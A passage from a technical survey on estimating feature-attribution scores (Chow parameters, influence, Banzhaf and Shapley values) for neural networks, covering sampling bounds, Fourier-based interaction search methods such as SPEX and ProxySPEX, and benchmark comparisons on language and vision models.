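Shi and colleagues also use their diagrams to find how many inputs must flip before a decision changes. They join the neurons' circuits into one circuit for the whole network and compile that again, which is the harder step because the joined circuit may not allow fast counting. On handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data both had very high accuracy but differed greatly in how many flips they could withstand. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) gives another way to build the diagrams,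 using boosting, and applies it to verifying binarised networks. Its neurons have ±1 inputs and outputs, as in Chow's theorem.

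## How many model runs does it take to estimate the scores?

A compiled diagram gives exact scores, but few networks are small or regular enough to compile. For the rest, an experimenter estimates the scores by running the model on randomly chosen masks and averaging the results. Each run evaluates the model under one mask, and the number of runs usually determines how much computation the estimate takes.

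### Direct sampling

A Chow parameter is an average, f̂({i}) = E[f(x) · xᵢ]. To estimate it, draw m random masks, run the model on each, multiply each output by xᵢ and take the mean. If the output is ±1, so is every term. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the mean of m independent terms can stray from the true value:

Pr[error ≥ ε] ≤ 2 · exp(−mε²/2).

For a single coefficient and a failure probability δ, this gives the figure in lecture notes from MIT, a number of masks of order log(1/δ)/ε². To get all n + 1 Chow parameters right at once, let each fail with probability at most δ/(n + 1). The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ, and solving for m gives

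m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2(n + 1)/δ).

With 1,000 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 800 × 12.2, or about 9,800 masks.

The same set of masks can be used to estimate every feature's score because each mask sets all thousand switches at once. Multiplying the recorded outputs by x₇ gives the terms for feature 7, and multiplying them by x₈ gives those for feature 8. The estimates depend on one another, but adding up their failure probabilities doesn't require independence. The number of masks needed depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so a million features would need about 15,300 masks.

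Influence requires a comparison between two masks that differ only in feature i. The estimate is the share of random masks at which flipping xᵢ changes the output. Its terms are 0 or 1, half as wide a range, so Hoeffding's bound becomes 2 · exp(−2mε²), and

m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2n/δ),

which is 200 × 12.2, or about 2,440 flips per feature. All features can share the unflipped masks, but each flipped mask tests only one of them. The total is therefore about 2.4 million runs. Recycling the random masks doesn't help, since two of them typically differ at about 500 of the 1,000 switches. The exception is a function known to be monotone, or a single threshold neuron, where the size of the Chow parameter is the influence and 9,800 masks are enough.

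An error of 0.05 is also coarse, since every Chow parameter in a majority vote of 1,001 inputs is only about 0.025. Halving the error ε quadruples the number of masks. Small influences are also hard to measure. If a function of 1,000 features has a total influence of 2, the average influence is 0.002. Estimating an influence of that size to within about 20 per cent takes about 25 observed changes in the output, which requires about 12,500 flips of that one feature.

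### Fitting a linear model

Many attribution methods fit a linear model to the outputs on random masks, which estimates the same Chow parameters when the switches are independent fair coins. The switches are then uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the best slope for xᵢ is its covariance with the output, E[f(x) · xᵢ].

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) treats each training example as a switch, with xᵢ = +1 if example i is in the training set. The output f(x) is the resulting network's margin on one test image, meaning how strongly it prefers the correct label to the best alternative. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had found that linear models, which they called datamodels, predict such margins well. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the slopes of the best linear fit are the degree-1 Fourier coefficients, and that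 the fit's mean squared error is the total Fourier weight at degree 2 and above. They code absent examples as 0 rather than −1, which doubles each slope to 2f̂({i}), the Banzhaf value. The theorem also covers masks that keep each feature with a probability other than ½, once the coefficients are redefined to match.

Practitioners often add a lasso penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute slopes, to get a short list of features. On fair-coin masks, the lasso moves every degree-1 coefficient towards zero by λ and sets it to zero if its size is below λ. With λ = 0.1, coefficients of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.08 become 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The ranking stays the same, but the ratio of the first coefficient to the second rises from about three to eight, which exaggerates the first feature's relative importance. A ridge penalty, on the squared slopes, shrinks all coefficients by the same factor, so their ratios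 don't change.

On a finite sample, a linear fit is usually more accurate than plain averaging, because switches in random masks are correlated by chance and least squares corrects for this. If the function is exactly additive, n + 1 linearly independent masks determine all its scores without error, while a plain average over the same masks is still noisy.

### Measuring the error without the fit

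An additive explanation is only as good as the share of the variation it captures, and noise stability can measure that share without any fitting. In the formula Stab_ρ[f] = W⁰ + ρW¹ + ρ²W² + …, every term from degree 2 onwards shrinks by at least a factor of ρ². Writing B for the total weight E[f²], and h for Stab_ρ[f]/B, Saunshi and colleagues obtain

(weight at degree 2 or more)/B ≤ (1 − h)/(1 − ρ²).

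This bound can be misleadingly low, because B includes the squared average output W⁰. Suppose a margin averages 5 and has variance 1, all of it from interactions. The weight at degree 2 or more is then 1/26 of B, about 4 per cent, although additive scores explain none of the variation. If the average is zero, h is at most ρ and the bound never falls below ½, even for a perfectly additive function, so any value below ½ is partly due to a nonzero average.

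Subtracting the constant solves this. Let s be (Stab_ρ[f] − W⁰)/Var[f]. The same reasoning gives

1 − R² ≤ (ρ − s)/(ρ − ρ²)

for the best additive explanation. On the selector the bound is exactly ½ at every ρ. On the majority of three it is ¼(1 + ρ), close to the true ¼ when ρ is small. A small ρ has a price, since the division magnifies any sampling error in s.

Saunshi and colleagues' main procedure makes the same trade-off. They estimate the noise stability at 0, ρ and 2ρ from pairs of masks, fit a quadratic in ρ with non-negative coefficients, and take W⁰ and W¹ from its constant and linear coefficients. Subtracting both from E[f²] gives the error of the best linear fit. An error of size η in the stability estimates causes an error of about η/ρ in W¹, and ignoring the higher degrees adds an error of order ρ². With ρ = √ε, both are of order ε if η is about ε^1.5, which takes on the order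 of 1/ε³ runs. This number doesn't depend on the number of features, n, because the procedure uses one number from each pair of masks and estimates nothing for individual features. Linear regression can need on the order of n/ε² runs.

For the test, Saunshi and colleagues trained networks on random halves of a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. At each noise level, they used 600 pairs of overlapping halves and trained on each half with ten random seeds, which made 12,000 networks per level. By comparison, Ilyas and colleagues had trained around a million networks to fit their datamodels. Among 1,000 test images, almost half had an estimated error below 10 per cent of B. The fit looked best for images that the networks confidently got right or wrong, and much worse for those near the decision boundary.

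Both findings are relative to B, so they include the effect of the constant. Confident predictions have a large average margin, which lowers the ratio whether or not the training examples act additively. About 44 per cent of the images had a normalised stability h above 0.9. The experiment used values of ρ no higher than 0.2, where h can exceed 0.9 only if the squared average makes up at least 87 per cent of B. The experiment shows that a constant plus a linear term predicts the margins well, but it doesn't give the R² of the linear term.

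When a run takes a fraction of a second, it is simpler to fit the linear model and check its R² on fresh masks. The noise test is useful when there are far more features than feasible runs, as is the case when each run requires training a network.

### Searching for large interactions

If the additive part explains too little, the next step is to find the interactions. The same random masks can be used to estimate them, because f(x) · x^S is ±1 for every set S and can be computed without a new run. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of shared masks needed to keep the error on every listed coefficient below 0.05, again with failure probability 0.01.

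| Coefficients of a ±1 function of 1,000 features | How many there are | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 0 and 1 | 1,001 | 9,800 |
| Up to degree 2 | 500,501 | 14,700 |
| Up to degree 3 | 166,667,501 | 19,400 |
| All | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 559,000 |

Half a million runs would contain enough information for every coefficient, but no computer can go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets. Very few of them matter, though. Since the squared coefficients sum to 1, at most 1/τ² coefficients can have size τ or more, as lecture notes from Princeton University point out. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way to locate these few in 1989, for use in cryptography, and Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned it into a learning method in 1991. The search works like this:

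1. Start with all sets in one bucket.
2. Split every bucket in two, according to whether its sets contain the next feature.
3. Estimate each new bucket's weight, the sum of its squared coefficients, to within τ²/4.
4. Discard the buckets with an estimate below τ²/2, and go back to step 2 until every feature has had its turn.

A set whose coefficient has size τ or more gives its bucket a weight of at least τ² at every stage, so the search never discards that bucket. Every bucket the search keeps has a true weight of at least τ²/4, so it keeps at most 4/τ² buckets at each stage. At the end, each bucket holds one set. On the selector with τ = ½, the first split puts weight ½ on each side, and the second gives four buckets of weight ¼ each. The third separates the four sets with non-zero coefficients from four empty buckets.

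Step 3 has to estimate a sum over astronomically many sets, and it does so with pairs of masks. Suppose the search has dealt with the first k features, and a bucket holds the sets whose members among those k are exactly A. Draw a random mask x, then redraw only its first k switches to get y. The bucket's weight is

E[f(x) · x^A · f(y) · y^A].

When we expand both outputs, a pair of terms averages to zero unless both sets contain exactly A among the first k features and agree on all the others. The average is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients in the bucket.

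*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) guarantees that the final list contains every coefficient of size τ or more and none below τ/2. The number of runs is n log n times a factor that depends on τ and δ. That is modest in theory, but for 1,000 features and τ = ½, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 8,000 pairs of runs per stage, even if all buckets at a stage share them. Over 1,000 stages, that is 16 million runs to find at most four coefficients of size ½ or more.

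The search is more practical on small networks. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applies it to the three blocks of a learned code called TurboAE, adjusting the threshold to isolate the largest coefficient, and finds that one block has several equally large ones. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* adds a filter that rejects a neuron if its values match a product of neurons already in the set. Without this filter, a simple dependence could show up as many large interactions, because two neurons that always fire together in the recorded activity patterns are interchangeable in every product. Adding up the squared coefficients the search finds estimates each neuron's influence, but leaves out interactions below the threshold. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* rely on sparsity to avoid most of the model runs.

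### When exact scores are possible

With 20 features or fewer, an experimenter can run the model on every mask, about a million at most, and compute every score exactly. With more features, the feasibility of exact computation depends on the model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when removing a feature means substituting a reference value, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees. For sigmoid networks, recurrent ReLU networks and ensembles of trees that vote on a class, no polynomial-time method exists unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

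The proof for networks constructs a network that simulates a weighted vote, in which features act as voters. A feature's Shapley value exceeds a certain level exactly when that voter can ever change the outcome. Recognising a powerless voter, like Luxembourg in 1957, is known to be hard when the weights are large numbers. A weighted vote is monotone, so a voter's influence and Banzhaf value are also zero exactly when the voter is powerless. Those scores are therefore just as hard to compute exactly, even for a single threshold neuron.

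The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because Shapley values are additive. If an ensemble sums its trees, a program can compute the values for each tree separately and add them. This doesn't work if the trees vote. Marzouk and colleagues show that a vote can encode a logic puzzle. Their ensemble has one tree for each clause, plus enough trees that always vote no that the vote passes only if every clause holds.

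Fourier scores are also tractable for sums of trees. Each leaf is a product of factors (1 ± xᵢ)/2, one for each test on the path to it, and expanding the product gives the leaf's Fourier coefficients. The influence of a feature is (E[f(x)²] − E[f(x)f(x′)])/2, where x′ is the mask x with that feature flipped, and both averages reduce to sums over pairs of leaves.

Banzhaf values sometimes take less time to compute than Shapley values. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (2025) gives a method for logical formulas broken down into a tree of independent or mutually exclusive parts. It computes all the Banzhaf values in time proportional to the size of the tree, while Shapley values take longer by a factor of the number of variables squared. The method differentiates the probability that the formula is true, which gives Owen's gradient at the centre of the cube. But computing Banzhaf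 values for general formulas is still #P-hard, according to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025). This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) proves the same for a classifier as simple as a weighted vote among the nearest training examples. Its exact algorithm is fast only when the weights are small whole numbers or all equal.

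Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that exact Shapley values for binarised neural networks take polynomial time to compute if the number of neurons per layer is bounded, but are hard to compute otherwise, even at constant depth. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable lower and upper bounds on a neural network's exact values. Sampling can still estimate the scores to within an error of ε, but hardness of this kind makes it unlikely that there is a fast general test of whether a very small score is exactly zero.

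### Which estimators work best

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to estimate Banzhaf values with a fixed number of model runs. Monte Carlo sampling measures marginal contributions one feature at a time. Maximum Sample Reuse, from Wang and Jia, uses every mask for every feature, subtracting the average output without the feature from the average output with it. The Kernel Banzhaf method draws masks in complementary pairs, x and −x, and fits a linear model.

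The Fourier expansion predicts how they compare. With 20 runs per feature, the squared errors of the estimated Chow parameters add up to roughly the following amounts.

| Estimator | Predicted total squared error | Median relative error, 101 features (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | (2W² + 3W³ + 4W⁴ + …)/10 | 0.0123 |
| Maximum Sample Reuse | Var[f]/20 | 0.0547 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | (W³ + W⁵ + W⁷ + …)/9 | 0.0008 |

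A feature's marginal contribution varies between masks only because of interactions, so Monte Carlo sampling has no error on an additive function. Sample reuse must average out the effects of all the other features. For a nearly additive function, its formula gives a relative error of 0.05, and the median errors on the seven datasets with more than ten features were between 0.048 and 0.055. In worst-case theory, however, sample reuse needs fewer runs, about n/ε compared with about n²/ε for Monte Carlo. Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest error on all eight datasets, usually by a factor of ten or more. Its linear fit accounts for the additive part of the function, and pairing x with −x cancels the constant and every interaction of even degree, because a product of an even number of switches has the same value at both.

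Shapley values depend only on coefficients of odd degree, so pairing helps in estimating them too. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a method called OddSHAP, which selects promising odd-degree terms with decision trees and then fits only those. The main competing method is Regression MSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025). It fits any convenient substitute model, computes the substitute's exact scores, and corrects them by applying sample reuse to the substitute's errors.

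With 40 runs per feature and trees as the substitute model, Regression MSR had 3.4 times less error on Shapley values than the best earlier method and 11 times less than the popular permutation sampling. The comparison somewhat favors Regression MSR, because the model under study on the larger datasets was itself a random forest. On those datasets, Banzhaf values were easier to estimate than Shapley values, with a relative error of 0.00006 against 0.00009. At about 100 runs per feature, OddSHAP ranked first on average over eight tasks, but Regression MSR was slightly more accurate on the language model and vision model tasks.

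All of these methods estimate signed scores. Regression MSR's correction relies on additivity. Influence isn't additive, so the correction can't fix an influence computed from a substitute model. A substitute with an R² of 0.99 on an output of variance 1 can completely miss an influence of 0.01, and checking a feature with an influence that small still requires flipping it.

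## Do the scores explain which inputs drive language and vision models?

When the inputs are words or image patches, most recent work fits a whole Fourier expansion to the model's outputs instead of ranking features by influence, because single-feature scores leave out how features combine. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the running example in *SPEX*, single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although each word is negative on its own. Anyone predicting the model's output from those scores would expect "Her acting fails to impress" to be rated more positive than the same sentence with both words masked.

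An idealised model of the sentence outputs −1 if exactly one of the two words is present and +1 otherwise, so f is the product of their switches. Each word then has Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero and an influence of 1. The influences show that both words matter, but only the Fourier coefficient of the pair shows that they act together.

### Structured masks and error correction

A text of 1,000 words has about 166 million triples, too many to fit one by one. The Goldreich–Levin search avoids listing them but needs millions of runs. *SPEX* gets by with tens of thousands by choosing its masks so that a few large coefficients stand out:

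1. **Group the coefficients.** Draw eight random patterns, each a list of switches to flip, and run the model under all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of them. A product x^S changes sign under a pattern that flips an odd number of its members. If two products respond alike to all eight patterns, these masks cannot tell them apart, and their coefficients add together (up to sign). The outputs therefore give 256 sums, one for each group of sets. When few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one of them.
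2. **Shift the masks.** Flip a further selection of switches in all 256 masks and run the model again. A group's sum changes sign if its dominant set contains an odd number of the selected switches, so every shift gives one yes-or-no fact about that set.
3. **Decode the set.** Testing the switches one at a time would take n shifts. *SPEX* takes its shifts from a BCH code, a classic error-correcting code in digital communications, and needs only 55 of them for 1,000 features. A receiver uses parity checks of this kind to find which bits of a message have flipped, and here the members of the set play the part of the flipped bits.
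4. **Subtract and repeat.** The method uses three independent groupings. Once it has identified a set, it estimates the coefficient and subtracts it from all three, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group.

The selector is small enough to work through by hand. If x₃ is held at +1 while x₁ and x₂ run through their four settings, the set {3} is indistinguishable from the empty set, and {1, 3} from {1}. The four sums are ½ for "∅ or {3}", −½ for "{1} or {1, 3}", ½ for "{2} or {2, 3}" and ½ for "{1, 2} or {1, 2, 3}". When x₃ is set to −1, the first two sums change sign, so they belong to {3} and {1, 3}. The other two don't, so they belong to {2} and {1, 2}. With three switches, this method uses all eight masks, so it saves no evaluations.

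In a real model, the smaller coefficients in a group act as noise and can reverse some of the signs. The basic decoder always succeeds when the number of wrong signs plus the size of the set is at most five, so it can identify a pair despite three wrong signs. A refined version gives more weight to signs whose sums are farther from zero.

For an input of 1,000 words, the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, counting the unshifted masks. There is no proof that this is enough for a given model, and the method can fail if many coefficients are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers some separate evidence of sparsity. It found that the vast majority of interactions in the language models it examined are close to zero.

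### How well the fits predict masked outputs

*SPEX* was tested on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classifies 160 film reviews, and the output is its logit for "positive". The other two use a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 100 examples each. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features. DROP contains questions that need counting or arithmetic over a passage, with words as features. The output for both is how likely the model is to produce its original answer.

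Faithfulness is the R² on 10,000 fresh random masks per example. LIME is a lasso fit that gives more weight to masks that remove little of the input. The last column shows the best fit that includes every interaction up to some degree, where that was feasible.

| Task and number of features | *SPEX* | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | All interactions up to a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 (degree 4) |
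| Reviews, 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 | Not feasible |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | Not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 (degree 2) |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | Not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 (degree 4) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 (degree 3) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | Not feasible |

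Interactions matter, but the gain from including them ranges from 0.49 on short HotpotQA inputs to 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, where even *SPEX* leaves half of the variation unexplained. SHAP's negative figures are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the complete and empty inputs, but they don't have to predict its outputs on inputs in between.

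HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The top ten interactions from *SPEX* overlapped with these labels more than the top ten from either of two rival interaction methods, at every number of runs tried. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction from *SPEX* consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. But the labels are a flat list, as *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects, so they can confirm that the sentences are relevant but not that the model combines them as the fit describes.

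A trick question provides a more convincing check. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model has to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gets this wrong 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributes the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while *SPEX* finds a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model is answering the familiar version of the puzzle. The Llama model is right only 11.8 per cent of the time. For that model, the fit gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. These scores were surprising, because the warning is a reason not to pull, but they correctly predicted that deleting the sentence would help, and accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent. This check used only one prompt.

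### Boosted trees instead of designed masks

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per input takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* replaces the designed masks with uniformly random ones and looks for interactions by fitting gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, to the recorded outputs. The fitted model is a sum of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. *ProxySPEX* then converts the trees into a Fourier expansion, keeps the largest coefficients and, if that helps on held-out masks, re-estimates them by regression.

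The conversion is exact and needs no further runs of the model. A program works upwards from the leaves. At each split on a switch i, it multiplies the expansions of the two subtrees by (1 + xᵢ)/2 and (1 − xᵢ)/2 and adds the results, as in the selector's expansion. A tree of depth d has at most on the order of 4^d coefficients, and the program adds the expansions of the separate trees.

*ProxySPEX* used four test sets: 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned photographs. Each photograph was divided into 48 patches, which together with the words of its caption gave 60 to 85 features. The model for the photographs was CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. The budgets ranged from 2n·log₂n to 8n·log₂n masks, or about 4,100 to 16,400 for a review of 256 words.

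At these budgets, *ProxySPEX* had roughly 15 to 25 per cent higher faithfulness than a lasso. The lasso levelled off as masks were added, while the boosted trees in *ProxySPEX* kept improving. *SPEX* was competitive with the lasso only at the larger budgets. On the reviews and the photographs, *ProxySPEX* matched *SPEX*'s faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the faithfulness of the full fit.

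Boosted trees do well on functions whose large interactions come with large lower-order ones, because a tree grows greedily and splits on a word only if that split already reduces the error. In the idealised "never fails" model, knowing only one of the words doesn't reduce the error, so nothing favours splitting on either. If the single words also have coefficients, the tree splits on one of them and can then split on the other further down, which captures their interaction.

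*ProxySPEX* measures this property on 20 inputs from the review and photograph tasks. For each set whose coefficient is among the k largest, it takes the subsets with one feature removed and computes the share whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The average share was above 80 per cent for every k tried. However, a high average can reflect low degree as well as hierarchy. A single feature has only the empty set below it, so it scores 100 per cent whenever the average output is among the largest coefficients. If four in five of the largest coefficients belonged to single features, the average would reach 80 per cent even without hierarchy.

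The comparison of fitting methods is better evidence. Given the same masks of film reviews, boosted trees predicted the outputs much better than a lasso, random forests or small neural networks did. But boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions, with no terms for smaller sets of inputs. *ProxySPEX* gives this as its main limitation. It also notes more generally that if the trees fit badly, their interactions may have little to do with the model. Long lists of interactions are also harder to read than single scores.

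### Shapley values from a Fourier fit

Shapley values take little extra computation once a Fourier fit is available. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) use this in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* to explain many inputs with a single fit. They fit the model itself, as a function of binary features, rather than the masked versions of one input. The fit is exact for trees and approximate for other models.

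Computing the SHAP values no longer requires an exponential sum, because each product of features in the fit contributes separately, as in the Shapley formula for masks. If the input and a reference point differ in an odd number of a product's features, the features that differ split the change equally. Otherwise they get nothing. A feature's SHAP value is the sum of its shares over all products, averaged over the reference points. Gorji and colleagues report that this is orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP, the usual sampling method, which starts over for every input. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea of a reusable fit to models of biological sequences.

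The weak point is the error from coefficients the fit omits. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a bound on the error in SHAP values in terms of the fit's root-mean-square error. Any such bound must multiply the root-mean-square error by a large factor when there are many features. For example, approximating the AND of 30 features by the constant −1 gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.00006, but it changes each Shapley value at the complete input by 0.067, about a thousand times as much.

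ProxySHAP, the main successor to *ProxySPEX*, drops the Fourier step (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*). Like *ProxySPEX*, it fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but it computes Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from the leaves. This avoids the 4^d growth, so the trees can be deep. ProxySHAP can then estimate the trees' error and correct for it. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, because its noise can outweigh the benefit on larger problems.

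Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP had lower error than *ProxySPEX* across 54 datasets, often by orders of magnitude. In many of the tabular tasks, the models being explained were themselves boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for language models, vision models and graph networks. On 200 image–caption pairs with CLIP, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than *ProxySPEX* in about a tenth of the computing time.

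ProxySHAP looks like the better choice for computing Shapley or Banzhaf scores of an input. But it doesn't replace the Fourier step for influence, because it extracts only scores that are additive across leaves, which influence is not.

### What the fits imply about influence

Neither *SPEX* nor *ProxySPEX* tests a ranking by influence, though *ProxySPEX* lists the formula for influence in a table of conversions. The faithfulness figures still give some information about total influence. The best fit with all interactions up to degree k captures exactly the Fourier weight up to degree k, so the increase in R² from one degree to the next is the share of weight at the higher degree.

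For reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² is 0.84, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00 for fits of degree 1 to 4. The shares of variance at each degree are therefore about 0.84, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01, and total influence is about 0.84 + 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 1.21 times the variance. The bound R² ≥ 2 − I[f]/Var[f] then gives at least 0.79 for additive scores, close to the actual 0.84. For HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, R² is 0.38, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84. If the missing 16 per cent is real weight at degree 5 or more, total influence is at least 2.4 times the variance, and the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. As expected, a question that needs facts from several sentences is much further from additive than the sentiment of a short review.

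A fit also gives the influence of each word, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets that contain the word. This works for large influences, but a fit can miss smaller ones. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, *SPEX* kept 82 coefficients on average and reached an R² of 0.71. Most words appear in none of those sets, and the fit shows only that the influence of each such word is at most 0.29 of the variance.

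Both papers test removal by using the fitted function to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, then removing them and running the model. Features chosen by *ProxySPEX* changed the output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by a lasso. This supports the fitted function, but a ranking by influence could easily do worse. In the idealised "never fails" model, both words rank highest by influence, yet removing both leaves the output unchanged. The fitted function shows that removing only one changes it.

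### Direct tests of influence-like scores

Two papers from 2021 came closer to scoring features by influence. One of them, *Influence decompositions for neural network attribution* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan), splits a feature's influence by how many inputs have to change together before the classification changes. In a majority of three with all inputs present, for example, removing one input leaves the result unchanged and removing any two flips it, so a method that perturbs one input at a time would miss all three. The decomposition correctly identified such cases in synthetic functions. On standard image networks, it gave different attributions from existing methods, but this does not yet show that its attributions are better.

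Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, use total Sobol indices, which physicists and economists had long used to find the inputs that cause most of the variance in a system's output. A feature's total index is the share of the output's variance that involves the feature, alone or in interactions. It is estimated as half the mean squared change in output when the feature is redrawn at random, divided by the output's variance. If the feature is on or off with equal probability, redrawing flips it half the time, and the index equals the feature's influence divided by the output's variance.

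Their image experiment uses masks that dim each region by a random amount, so the index only generalises influence there. Their text experiment uses on/off masks that keep each word with probability ½, so it is a true test of influence rankings, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. They scored the words of 1,000 film-review texts, removed up to 20 words from each in order of score, and tracked the classifier's performance. Lower numbers mean that the ranking placed the important words nearer the top.

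| Ranking of words | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods (range of four) | 0.682–0.689 | 0.529–0.541 |
| Influence | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Influence, with the sign from removing the word alone | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Removing each word alone | 0.531 | 0.440 |

Influence narrowly beat the gradient methods but clearly lost to the simplest method, removing each word alone. Part of the gap arises because influence ignores direction. A word that holds the score down can have a large influence, even though removing it raises the score. Adding a sign corrects much of this. The rest of the gap probably comes from the masks, since the test removes a few words from the complete text, whereas influence averages over texts with half their words missing. When Fel and colleagues removed only about 5 per cent of the words at a time, the BERT score fell to 0.527, matching the result for removing each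 word alone.

The methods ranked differently on images. Fel and colleagues divided each of 2,000 photographs into 121 regions, ran the network 3,936 times per image, and deleted pixels in order of score. On a ResNet50V2 network, the Sobol ranking scored 0.121, slightly better than integrated gradients at 0.123. A random order scored 0.235, and blocking out one region at a time scored 0.350. Integrated gradients scored better than the Sobol ranking on the other three networks.

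The most informative comparison is with RISE, which averages random on/off masks weighted by the model's output. With fair-coin masks, this amounts to ranking regions by their Chow parameters. The Sobol ranking beat RISE on all four networks (for example, 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2) with half as many runs. Its highest score also fell inside the labelled object more often, by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points on two image collections. These gains may not come from counting interactions, because the two methods also differ in their masks and sampling.

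## Do they identify the neurons, attention heads and circuits that matter?

Inside a network, the features to score are components, and researchers usually want to find a circuit, the few components that together produce some behaviour. Trained networks often contain several components that can do the same job. Removing one component at a time misses these spares, whereas influence and Banzhaf values average over many masks and can in principle detect them. Few studies have tried such scores on real components, and only one of the studies described below computes influence.

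### Activation Spectroscopy

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* builds a function from the recorded on/off patterns of a layer's neurons, setting the output to zero for patterns that never occur. It then runs the Goldreich–Levin search on this function, with an added filter against redundant neurons.

The paper shows why the filter is needed through an example in which five neurons produce only four patterns. In all four, neuron 5 is on, and neurons 3 and 4 both equal the product x₁x₂. If the output equals x₃, it also equals the product of all five, so a search without the filter would report a five-neuron interaction where one neuron is enough. The filter rules out that interaction but keeps both {3} and {1, 2} as possible descriptions.

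The main test uses a function of four inputs that outputs +1 if x₃ and x₄ are both +1, if the values never fall from x₁ to x₄, or if they never rise. The published coefficients have size ⅝ for {3, 4}, ⅜ for {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and ⅛ for the other twelve sets. An input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of the sets that contain it. This is 6/64 + 18/64 = 0.375 for x₁ and 6/64 + 9/64 + 25/64 = 0.625 for x₃. x₂ also has 0.375 and x₄ has 0.625, so the total influence is 2. All four Chow parameters have size ⅛, so they would rank the inputs as equal, and the best additive explanation has an R² of only 4/63, about 6 per cent.

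The paper uses influence as the ground truth. The four influences, as shares of their total, are 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.3125. The table gives each method's total variation distance from these shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network | With a constant input | With 96 noise inputs, 1,000 samples | With 96 noise inputs, 50 samples |
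|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Activation Spectroscopy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |

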